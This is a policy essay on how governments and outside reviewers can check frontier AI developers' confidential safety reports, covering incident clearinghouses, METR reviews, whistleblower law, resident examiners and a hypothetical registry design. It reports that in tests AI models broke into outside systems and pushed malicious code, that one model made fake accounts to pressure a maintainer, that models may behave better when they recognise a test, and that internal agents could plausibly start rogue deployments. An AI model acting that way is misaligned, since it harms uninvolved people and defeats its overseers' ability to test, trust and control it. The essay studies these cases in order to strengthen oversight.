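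*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a government coordinator to whom anyone could report that a model had a dangerous ability. The coordinator would assess how urgent the report was and choose which agencies to tell. A report about hacking would go to cyber-defence officials, and one about pathogens to health and biosecurity agencies. This would save developers from having to work out which agencies to contact, and agencies from each having to ask every developer.

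The clearinghouse should take reports from other people as well as developers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that abilities can emerge unexpectedly after a model's release, and that the same model may cause quite different harms in different settings. A hospital engineer or university researcher may therefore find an ability or harm that the developer missed. California, New York and Illinois let members of the public report incidents, but do not require officials to read the reports.

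Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about flaws that could undermine AI safety or security, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Details of how they use the agreement are unclear. A company could find out through it that a rival's model had learned to evade a common safeguard, but the people who defend the electricity grid would not necessarily be told.

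A clearinghouse could also help governments share confidential information with each other. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This is practical because New York's AI office is part of its financial regulator. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn about an American model from European authorities.

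Each new recipient can also leak information, so a clearinghouse should usually share less than it receives. For example, an agency that protects water supplies needs to know that a model can attack a certain type of control system and how to defend that system, but it does not need the transcript of the attack.

### Putting the laws into practice

Many of these details depend on officials who are only beginning to carry out the laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California on how to do this. It interprets SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. One of the report's writers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

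Singer and colleagues identify three early choices that could shape the system for years: which companies it covers, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials sort reports of incidents.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions that determine the law's coverage. The current threshold depends on computing power, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) had earlier raised the problem of smaller models that reach worrying abilities through more efficient training. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much computing power a company used, but they can often test its released models. They can do neither for an internal model, so a confidential report from the developer may be the only practical starting point.

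California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it "approaches" each subject, such as protecting unreleased weights, while New York's law requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that operates in both states will probably write one framework for both, so New York's law may give Californians a more detailed framework too.

Incident reports need sorting because they can differ greatly in urgency. California's office must review every incident report from a developer, but the law does not say which to read first or whom to call. The office could decide now to answer any report of a model acting outside its test environment the same day, and to let a report of a paperwork error wait a month. It should publish those rules, which would help developers report correctly without revealing anything about any model. Singer and colleagues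 also say that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, which the Hugging Face breach suggests it does not yet do.

John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for letting companies choose their own safety methods, but a weaker one for letting them choose what to report, because officials can revise a reporting form every year.

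Congress may yet replace the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the stricter state bills had mostly failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had passed. It also found that the modest ones could be a model for a federal law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft federal bill closely follows the three state laws, including their incident reporting. If it also copied their definition of a critical safety incident, a breach like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported nationwide.

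A federal recipient would at least be closer to the agencies that can act on a report. All three states can already accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. California's law does not require the developer to send the state a copy of its federal report, so the Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving incident reports altogether. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy when it files the federal report.

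## How a confidential report can be checked

A developer can more easily slant a report that only one office reads than a published one. A rival or former employee may contradict a flattering public account of the developer's safeguards, but if the developer sends the same account in confidence to California's Office of Emergency Services, probably nobody who could correct it will see it. Officials may never learn that the developer left out a model or a failed test.

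A regulator can check a confidential report by testing the model, hearing from the company's employees, or sending experts to read its records, as Senate staff eventually did with the CIA's cables. It can also penalize false statements.

### Testing the model

A direct test can show that a report is wrong even when the developer believes it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project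 and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

A clean result is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because a tester may run the model too few times to see it misbehave. If a model has a nine in 43 chance of misbehaving each time, a tester who runs it only five times has a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it misbehaves once in a thousand runs, even 43 runs will miss this about 96 percent of the time.

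AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may have behaved well partly because they recognised the test. Testing the model also gives officials little information about the company, such as whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring system.

Testing can also do harm. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. Giving internet access was AISI's standard practice at the time but no longer is.

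### Reading the company's records

Some errors are visible only to someone who can compare a report with the material behind it. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued, partly from a small survey of how staff used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026), which reviewed this argument with access to non-public material, found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

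Having to show records to an outsider can also help a company find incidents it had missed. On 30 July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If a regulator had filed the July account without further checks, its records would have omitted one of the four incidents, even though the account was honest.

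### METR's October review

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on the internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

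METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This difference in reasoning matters more than the agreement, because good safeguards might keep the risk low as models improve, but the next version may not have the current models' limitations.

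The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a sound security reason for withholding the examples, but without them a careful reader of the redacted report would have trusted the monitoring too much. The summaries that California receives could easily mislead officials in the same way, because the law does not require developers to attach such examples.

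METR saw more than the public did, but only what Anthropic had written down, and a company may not know about its own failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the August report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers for chemical and biological risks, which it had not noticed earlier. A reviewer who read an internal report during those eleven months could not have found the gap from the text.

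### METR's assessment of four companies

METR had broader access earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. The companies also gave it private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving.

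METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means and opportunity to do so, and whether they might try. It concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

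The public cannot tell from the assessment which company had the weakest defences. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies and let them redact or anonymise their own information. It also let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. All four stayed, but a company that expected a bad result could have left, and readers would never have known it had taken part. The same problem arose with antidepressant trials that were never published in journals. A regulator could solve it by publishing the list of companies before the assessment begins.

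METR acknowledged that it felt pressure. Its work depends on good relationships with the companies, so it objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings. That is a reasonable editorial rule, but an inspector who did not need to be invited back might leave out fewer such claims.

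### Who controls the evidence

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could examine | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | Internal models and private information about their use and monitoring | Redact its own information or withdraw silently |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's report, October | The internal version of the report | Redact or veto the review |
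| Pace of research at Anthropic, August to October | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews, but not the unreleased models | Redact any non-public information |

Anthropic used its rights much more in the last of these. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use AI models free of charge. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

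METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a good minimum for any outside review, because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Anthropic's reason does not apply to a regulator, which should be able to read the redacted evidence.

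The private and public versions of Anthropic's August report also gave different impressions of the same facts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two that estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed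 the company's early-warning threshold.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can check Anthropic, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside. Gyges is right that METR cannot compel anything, but he goes too far if he means that its work has no value. METR found the miscounted survey answer and published its doubts about the monitoring, and Anthropic had no obvious commercial interest in either.

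Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. An auditor can check that a human expert reviewed 71 percent of the changes to a training pipeline, but whether the overall risk is "low" is a judgement that other experts cannot correct without seeing the evidence. Confidential review therefore works best for factual statements, which is another reason to ask developers for figures.

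METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole a key in March to the account it uses to access public models. In May, they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Employees who speak up

Employees are often the only people who can reveal that something is missing from a report. Testers will not ask for a model they have never heard of, but an engineer who uses it may notice that the company left it out.

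Companies can deter employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped this practice after journalists revealed it. California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting dangers, and from punishing them for doing so. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. A false summary could break the law.

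These protections apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a biologist who merely uses an unreported model may not. Covered employees can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the reports. An older Californian law partly fills these gaps by protecting any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of the law, but it does not help someone who sees a danger that breaks no law.

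Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their officers and directors on the reports at least quarterly. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of what employees report.

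The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors and former staff, and sometimes covers disclosures to the press. Protecting contractors matters in AI because outside firms build many tests. The evaluation partner whose misconfigured tests connected Claude to the internet might have been the first to notice the mistake.

No law can guarantee that somebody will report a problem. Only a few dozen people may know about a secret model, so an anonymous complaint can be easy to trace. Employees may also own shares that would lose value if their complaints were believed. A regulator should follow up every credible complaint, but it can infer almost nothing from a year without any.

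### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements by frontier developers about their safety frameworks, the catastrophic risk from their models, and how they manage that risk. The wording is not limited to public statements, so it should cover the confidential summaries. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

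That is not much money for a company with revenue above $500 million. If the state caught one false summary in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. Damage to the company's reputation might be a stronger deterrent, but only if the case became public. The penalty also doesn't help officials discover the falsehood.

The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair, because developers would otherwise be afraid to give any estimate, but it also makes interpretations hard to punish. After its models entered other organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the campaigner Nathan Calvin that includes the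 letter. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. A prosecutor would have struggled to show that the first version was a lie. Officials could reach their own view of such incidents by asking for the transcripts.

The EU's AI Act has a better rule on omissions. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million for leaving out an important test.

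### Voluntary testing and legal powers

American and British officials mostly depend on developers' permission to test models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre had agreements with five leading developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models never released to the public. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reported that developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. Testing these versions reveals more than testing the public one. But a company could withdraw at any time, and the centre could not demand documents or block a release. The federal framework that followed in August and AISI's tests in Britain are also voluntary.

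Voluntary access lets governments start without waiting for a new law, and engineers may explain more to a tester who is helping them fix a safeguard than to an official who might fine their employer. But voluntary access is least reliable when a company has something to hide. A developer that knows its new model behaves badly can offer officials an older one or say that its staff are too busy.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its document requests and inspections of general-purpose models with fines and limits on the models' sale in the EU. If a developer says in a confidential report that its test environments are secure, the Commission can check that claim.

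The OpenAI and Anthropic agent incidents are the first serious test of these powers. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. The Commission was still preparing to open a case more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, a slow pace compared with how quickly companies replace their models.

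The Commission may also lack authority over the incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers them. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and the January incident at Anthropic involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If they are right, the EU's strongest inspection powers begin only after the stage at which these failures occurred. The Commission could reply that the exemption was meant for experiments inside a laboratory and does not cover an attack on someone else's servers. Courts have not settled the question.

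### Resident examiners

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent.

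Anthropic began to do this with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that six METR staff had received company computers, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. METR could therefore check a statement against internal systems without waiting for Anthropic to choose the documents. Unlike in the October review, Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis that METR publishes.

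American nuclear power plants have been under stronger oversight for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each site. The operator must give them an office and the same immediate access as an employee, and may not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors work for the NRC, which moves them to another plant after about seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Anthropic's six evaluators outnumber the inspectors at many plants, but Anthropic can end their access, which a plant's operator cannot do to its inspectors.

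Resident inspectors can still miss a serious fault. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's lid. This had taken years, and inspectors had been at the plant throughout. The previous autumn, the operator had persuaded the NRC that it was safe to delay a shutdown for inspection, partly through letters that misdescribed its earlier checks of the lid. Nobody had compared those letters closely enough with the lid's actual condition. In 2006 the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million.

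An AI examiner could avoid this mistake by checking a few sentences from each confidential report against the original logs. If a company says that experts review 71 percent of training changes, the examiner could choose 100 changes at random and look for the reviews. Finding reviews for only 40 would be a strong sign that the figure was wrong. The examiner should choose the sample without telling the company in advance.

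Bank supervision shows that problems can go unfixed even after examiners find them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough, and depositors did not know about the findings because American law keeps them confidential. Better inspection would not have made supervisors act more forcefully or allowed depositors to see the findings.

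The main practical difficulty for AI is finding qualified examiners. According to The Next Web, the White House removed a new director of the Commerce Department's testing centre after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. Most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer or are close to someone who does, so a strict ban on such ties would leave a regulator with few candidates. The regulator could instead hire people with these ties, bar them from owning shares, and move them regularly between companies. It could also pay groups like METR from a levy on the industry, much as the NRC recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, so that developers would not choose their own examiners. Because there are few frontier developers, two or three examiners at each would make a team of perhaps 20 people.

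## How the regulator itself is held to account

Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its examiners had found many of its problems, so giving a regulator accurate information is not enough to prevent a failure. Officials may leave a report unopened, misunderstand it, or understand it and do nothing, and if the report is secret, outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

The hypothetical developer's experts used to review 88 percent of changes to its training pipeline and now review 71 percent. If an official filed the developer's report without reading it, several mechanisms could expose this failure, some much sooner than others.

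### Would anyone notice an unread report?

The easiest way to hold the regulator to account is to have it publish figures on how it handles reports. The number of reports an office receives is a poor measure of the office's own work. More useful figures would be how many reports officials read within 30 days, how many led to a question, and how many led a developer to change something. An office that received 40 reports and asked no questions probably did not read them carefully. But officials could improve the figures by asking every developer one trivial question, so the figures are poor evidence that anybody understood a report.

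An office may also stop publishing reports that the law requires it to publish. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's weapons-testing office had taken all its public reports offline, including the annual ones it is legally required to post. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to work out the military's weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable for new reports but less persuasive for old ones, which adversaries have had years to download.

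A legislator with clearance could ask for the developer's file, but would need staff who understand why a fall from 88 to 71 percent matters. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members this kind of advice. Legislators also need the agency to answer them. Congress gave the weapons-testing office 60 days to explain how a reorganisation had affected its work, but according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office had still not done so by May.

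An inspector general can pick random files and check whether anyone opened them. The inspector could also test whether officials understand what they read, by arranging for a developer to submit a report containing an impossible figure. Airport security has been tested in a similar way. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover testers had got fake explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure that counting screened passengers would not have revealed. California's State Auditor is already suited to this work because it can read agencies' confidential records and publishes its audit results.

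A court can order officials to act, which an inspector general usually cannot. But judges hear only the cases that people bring, and if officials left a report unread, nobody outside the regulator would know to bring one. Courts are more useful when the affected party already knows of a problem, as when a developer objects to an order or officials refuse a researcher's request for a document. The judge should be able to read the whole file and consult an expert who works for neither side.

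An advocate for affected people could bring cases for those who don't know a system has harmed them. Most US states have an office that represents households when a power company wants to raise its prices, and the office's lawyers can often read filings that the public cannot. In some British national-security cases, a lawyer with clearance sees secret evidence on behalf of a person who can't, but then generally may not discuss the case with that person, which makes it harder to represent them. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects whose movements the government had restricted must be told enough about the allegations to give this lawyer effective instructions. An AI advocate should likewise be free to ask people what happened to them.

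A written harm test requires officials to state, for each item they withhold, who could do damage with it, how, and when the danger will end. Since 2016, FOIA has required federal agencies to foresee a specific harm before they use most of its exemptions, and in 2021 an appeals court held that a general claim that disclosure would discourage frank discussion was not enough. This requirement does not apply when another statute exempts the information, and legislatures usually protect developers' reports by statute, so a new registry law would have to include its own test. Officials would also have to read a developer's report to complete the test.

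Automatic release after a set time would come too late to correct this mistake. But an official who knows that outsiders will be able to compare the report with the office's response in three years has a reason to open it now. American rules have long provided for the release of many classified records after 25 years, which is far too slow for AI. Release also requires that the file still exist. European authorities have to delete information about AI systems when they no longer need it, so a law that requires both deletion and release should specify which happens first.

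### The American testing centre and the White House

The US testing centre, which examines unreleased models, has few of these checks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article from 8 November, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff.

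The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said that President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

Two anonymous officials are limited evidence, but an earlier report is consistent with their account. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men about six months earlier to co-manage the centre. When Senator Ted Budd requested in June that the centre be able to publish,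 he addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and copied Lutnick (Budd, 2026), which suggests he saw the two men as the people to ask.

A White House official told The Information that the move was made because problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. This reasoning has some merit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June suspension, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

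Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. This is hard to rule out when the centre does not publish, because nobody can compare its findings with what the White House says about them.

The centre also published its findings selectively. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask why officials had blocked the centre's reports. His letter cites a joint British and American assessment from July, which the centre's parent institute had posted on its website. It found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But Khanna complained that the centre no longer published what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Officials may have had good reasons for both decisions, but without published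 criteria, a reader cannot tell whether they were based on security or politics.

### What independence requires

Congress used to protect regulators by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to affect most commissions that make binding rules, decide cases or sue companies (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection because of the institution's distinct history.

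The president will therefore probably be able to dismiss at will the leaders of an American AI regulator that has power over companies. The court did not fully define executive power, so it is less clear whether Congress could protect the head of a body that only tests models and publishes the results from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders, set the procedures the agency follows, and bar a commission from acting without a minimum number of members or a large majority.

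The weapons-testing office already has some of these protections. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the president to appoint the office's director without regard to party and with the Senate's consent. The president can dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. According to legislative notes reprinted by CustomsMobile, the director must include an unclassified version with any classified report sent to Congress.

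The president would have had to explain the director's dismissal to Congress, but the defence secretary could take away most of the director's staff with a memo. After one in May 2025, the office lost about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget, according to Defense News. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO also asked whether the office needed more secure workspace for classified programmes.

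The AI testing centre has much less funding to lose. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's figure for 2026 was about $15 million because it included half of a two-year loan.

In June, a House committee unanimously passed a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

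The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the centre stability but not much independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no protection from dismissal. The centre would have to publish its definition of a frontier system, an improvement on the secret federal framework, but could choose whether to publish any evaluation. It would report each year to two committees on its goals, its staffing and dangerous new capabilities, but not on whether anyone had acted on its findings. The arrangement would expire after five years.

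The draft bill also exempts what developers tell the centre from public-records requests and bars every level of government from using that information to regulate the developers' related activities. The FAA makes a similar promise to pilots, with exceptions for crimes and accidents that the bill lacks. If a developer told the centre that its model had attacked a hospital, a state regulator could not use that report to restrict the model.

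Congress could make the centre more independent by funding it for several years at a time, so that officials could not quickly punish it for one unwelcome report. Congress could also require the centre to send its results to the White House and the two committees on the same day. The White House could still act on the results quickly, but could not change them before legislators saw them. Administrations of both parties have objected to laws that make agencies report directly to Congress, so the committees might have to enforce this rule through the budget.

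### A registry is worth stealing

The details that make a registry more useful to officials also make it more useful to spies. The Congressional Research Service similarly warned that the 2026 executive order on frontier models could concentrate sensitive model details and cyber threat information in federal systems.

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human-resources agency, discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Most had applied for a security clearance or a government job, and the other 1.8 million were mainly applicants' spouses and partners. The clearance form runs to more than 100 pages and asks about debts, drug use, mental health and foreign friends. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints and, in a related theft, the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former government employees.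 American officials blamed China.

OPM's inspector general had warned about weak security for years but could not make the agency fix it. In November 2014 an audit found that 11 of the agency's 47 major computer systems were running without a valid security authorisation, and recommended that OPM consider shutting them down. OPM did not shut them down. A House committee concluded in 2016 that basic security measures could have delayed, limited or perhaps prevented the theft.

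A registry of frontier models would cover far fewer people but could hold every developer's weaknesses. Suppose each of ten developers has a 2 percent chance of having its own file stolen in any year, independently of the others. On average, thieves steal 0.2 files a year, and they almost never get all ten in the same year. If a regulator keeps copies of all ten files and also has a 2 percent chance of a break-in, the average doubles to 0.4 files a year, and the yearly chance of losing all ten at once rises to 2 percent.

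| Storage design | What the regulator keeps | What a thief could get from the regulator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central copy | Every developer's full file | Everything | One break-in exposes the whole industry |
| Minimal index | A short entry for each model and a hash of the full file, which stays with the developer | Which models exist and a few figures about each | A developer could delay access or destroy a file |
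| Inspection on site | Inspectors' notes | Very little | Officials cannot easily compare companies or notice that a report is missing |

A central copy is the easiest for officials to search, and it would survive a developer's bankruptcy. With a minimal index, officials can still compare the most important figures. They can use the hash to check that a developer has not rewritten its file after an accident, but not that the original file was true. For questions the index doesn't cover, they could ask every developer to search its own records and return only totals, as the FDA does with insurers through Sentinel. But developers have a stake in the answers about their models, while insurers have none in whether a drug is safe, so inspectors would have to check a sample.

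A minimal index combined with on-site inspection is probably the best choice for frontier models. The regulator could keep a central copy of anything that would not help an attacker.

### A worked design

Consider an imaginary national registry that covers ten developers and 40 models. Its entries follow the minimal-index design.

| Field | Where the details are | When the public can see it |
|---|---|---|
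| Model's developer, existence and general purpose | Index | On release, or six months after entry if the model is still unreleased |
| Dangerous capabilities | Verdicts in the index; test results with the developer | Verdicts after a year; working details only once defences exist |
| Internal use, including the number and share of training changes that experts review | Figures in the index; logs with the developer | As ranges, after a year |
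| Safeguards | Number of known weaknesses and repair deadlines in the index; everything else with the developer | Number each year; description a year after the repair |
| Weight security | Level, auditor and audit date in the index; diagrams with the developer | Level, auditor and date when the model's existence becomes public |
| Incidents | Date, cause and correction in the index | Within a year, once the developer has fixed the cause |
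| Hash of the full file | Index | When the model's existence becomes public |

Twenty people can read the whole index: twelve examiners, two auditors from the inspector general's office, two advocates for affected people and four technical staff who work for legislative committees. An examiner who needs a full file reads it at the developer's offices. A judge can read anything that bears on a case. Police and intelligence agencies have to apply in writing, and the inspector general sees every application.

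The registry's access log records who opened each entry, when and why. Nobody in the regulator's office can edit the log, and the inspector general gets a copy every day. If no examiner has opened a new report after ten working days, the system alerts the inspector general. The developer cannot see the log, because it would reveal which models worry the examiners.

A developer opens a registry entry for a model before starting a training run above a published threshold, and completes the entry before its staff first use the model. It updates the figures every 90 days, or within ten days of a significant change. After an incident, it has 72 hours to send a two-line notice. Examiners have 30 days to close each report or start an inquiry.

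**Triggers for action.** The office publishes most of its triggers:

- If the share of training changes that experts review falls by ten percentage points within a year, or the number of unreviewed changes doubles, examiners send questions within five days.
- If a model acts outside its test environment, a developer misses an update or a hash does not match, they inspect the company within a week.
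- If a test result passes the published danger level, the director decides within 14 days whether to restrict the model.

The hypothetical developer's share fell by 17 points and its unreviewed changes rose from 120 to 580 a month. Either change would have triggered questions. Because developers could try to stay just inside these limits, the office can keep a few additional triggers secret, as long as it tells everyone that they exist. The director can suspend a particular use of a model for up to 30 days. If the director takes no action after a trigger, they must give the inspector general written reasons.

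The office publishes an annual report giving the number of entries, late reports, questions, inspections and suspensions, and how often the director decided not to act. The report also lists the reasons for withholding information and any security breaches of the registry itself. The inspector general adds a chapter that the office may not edit.

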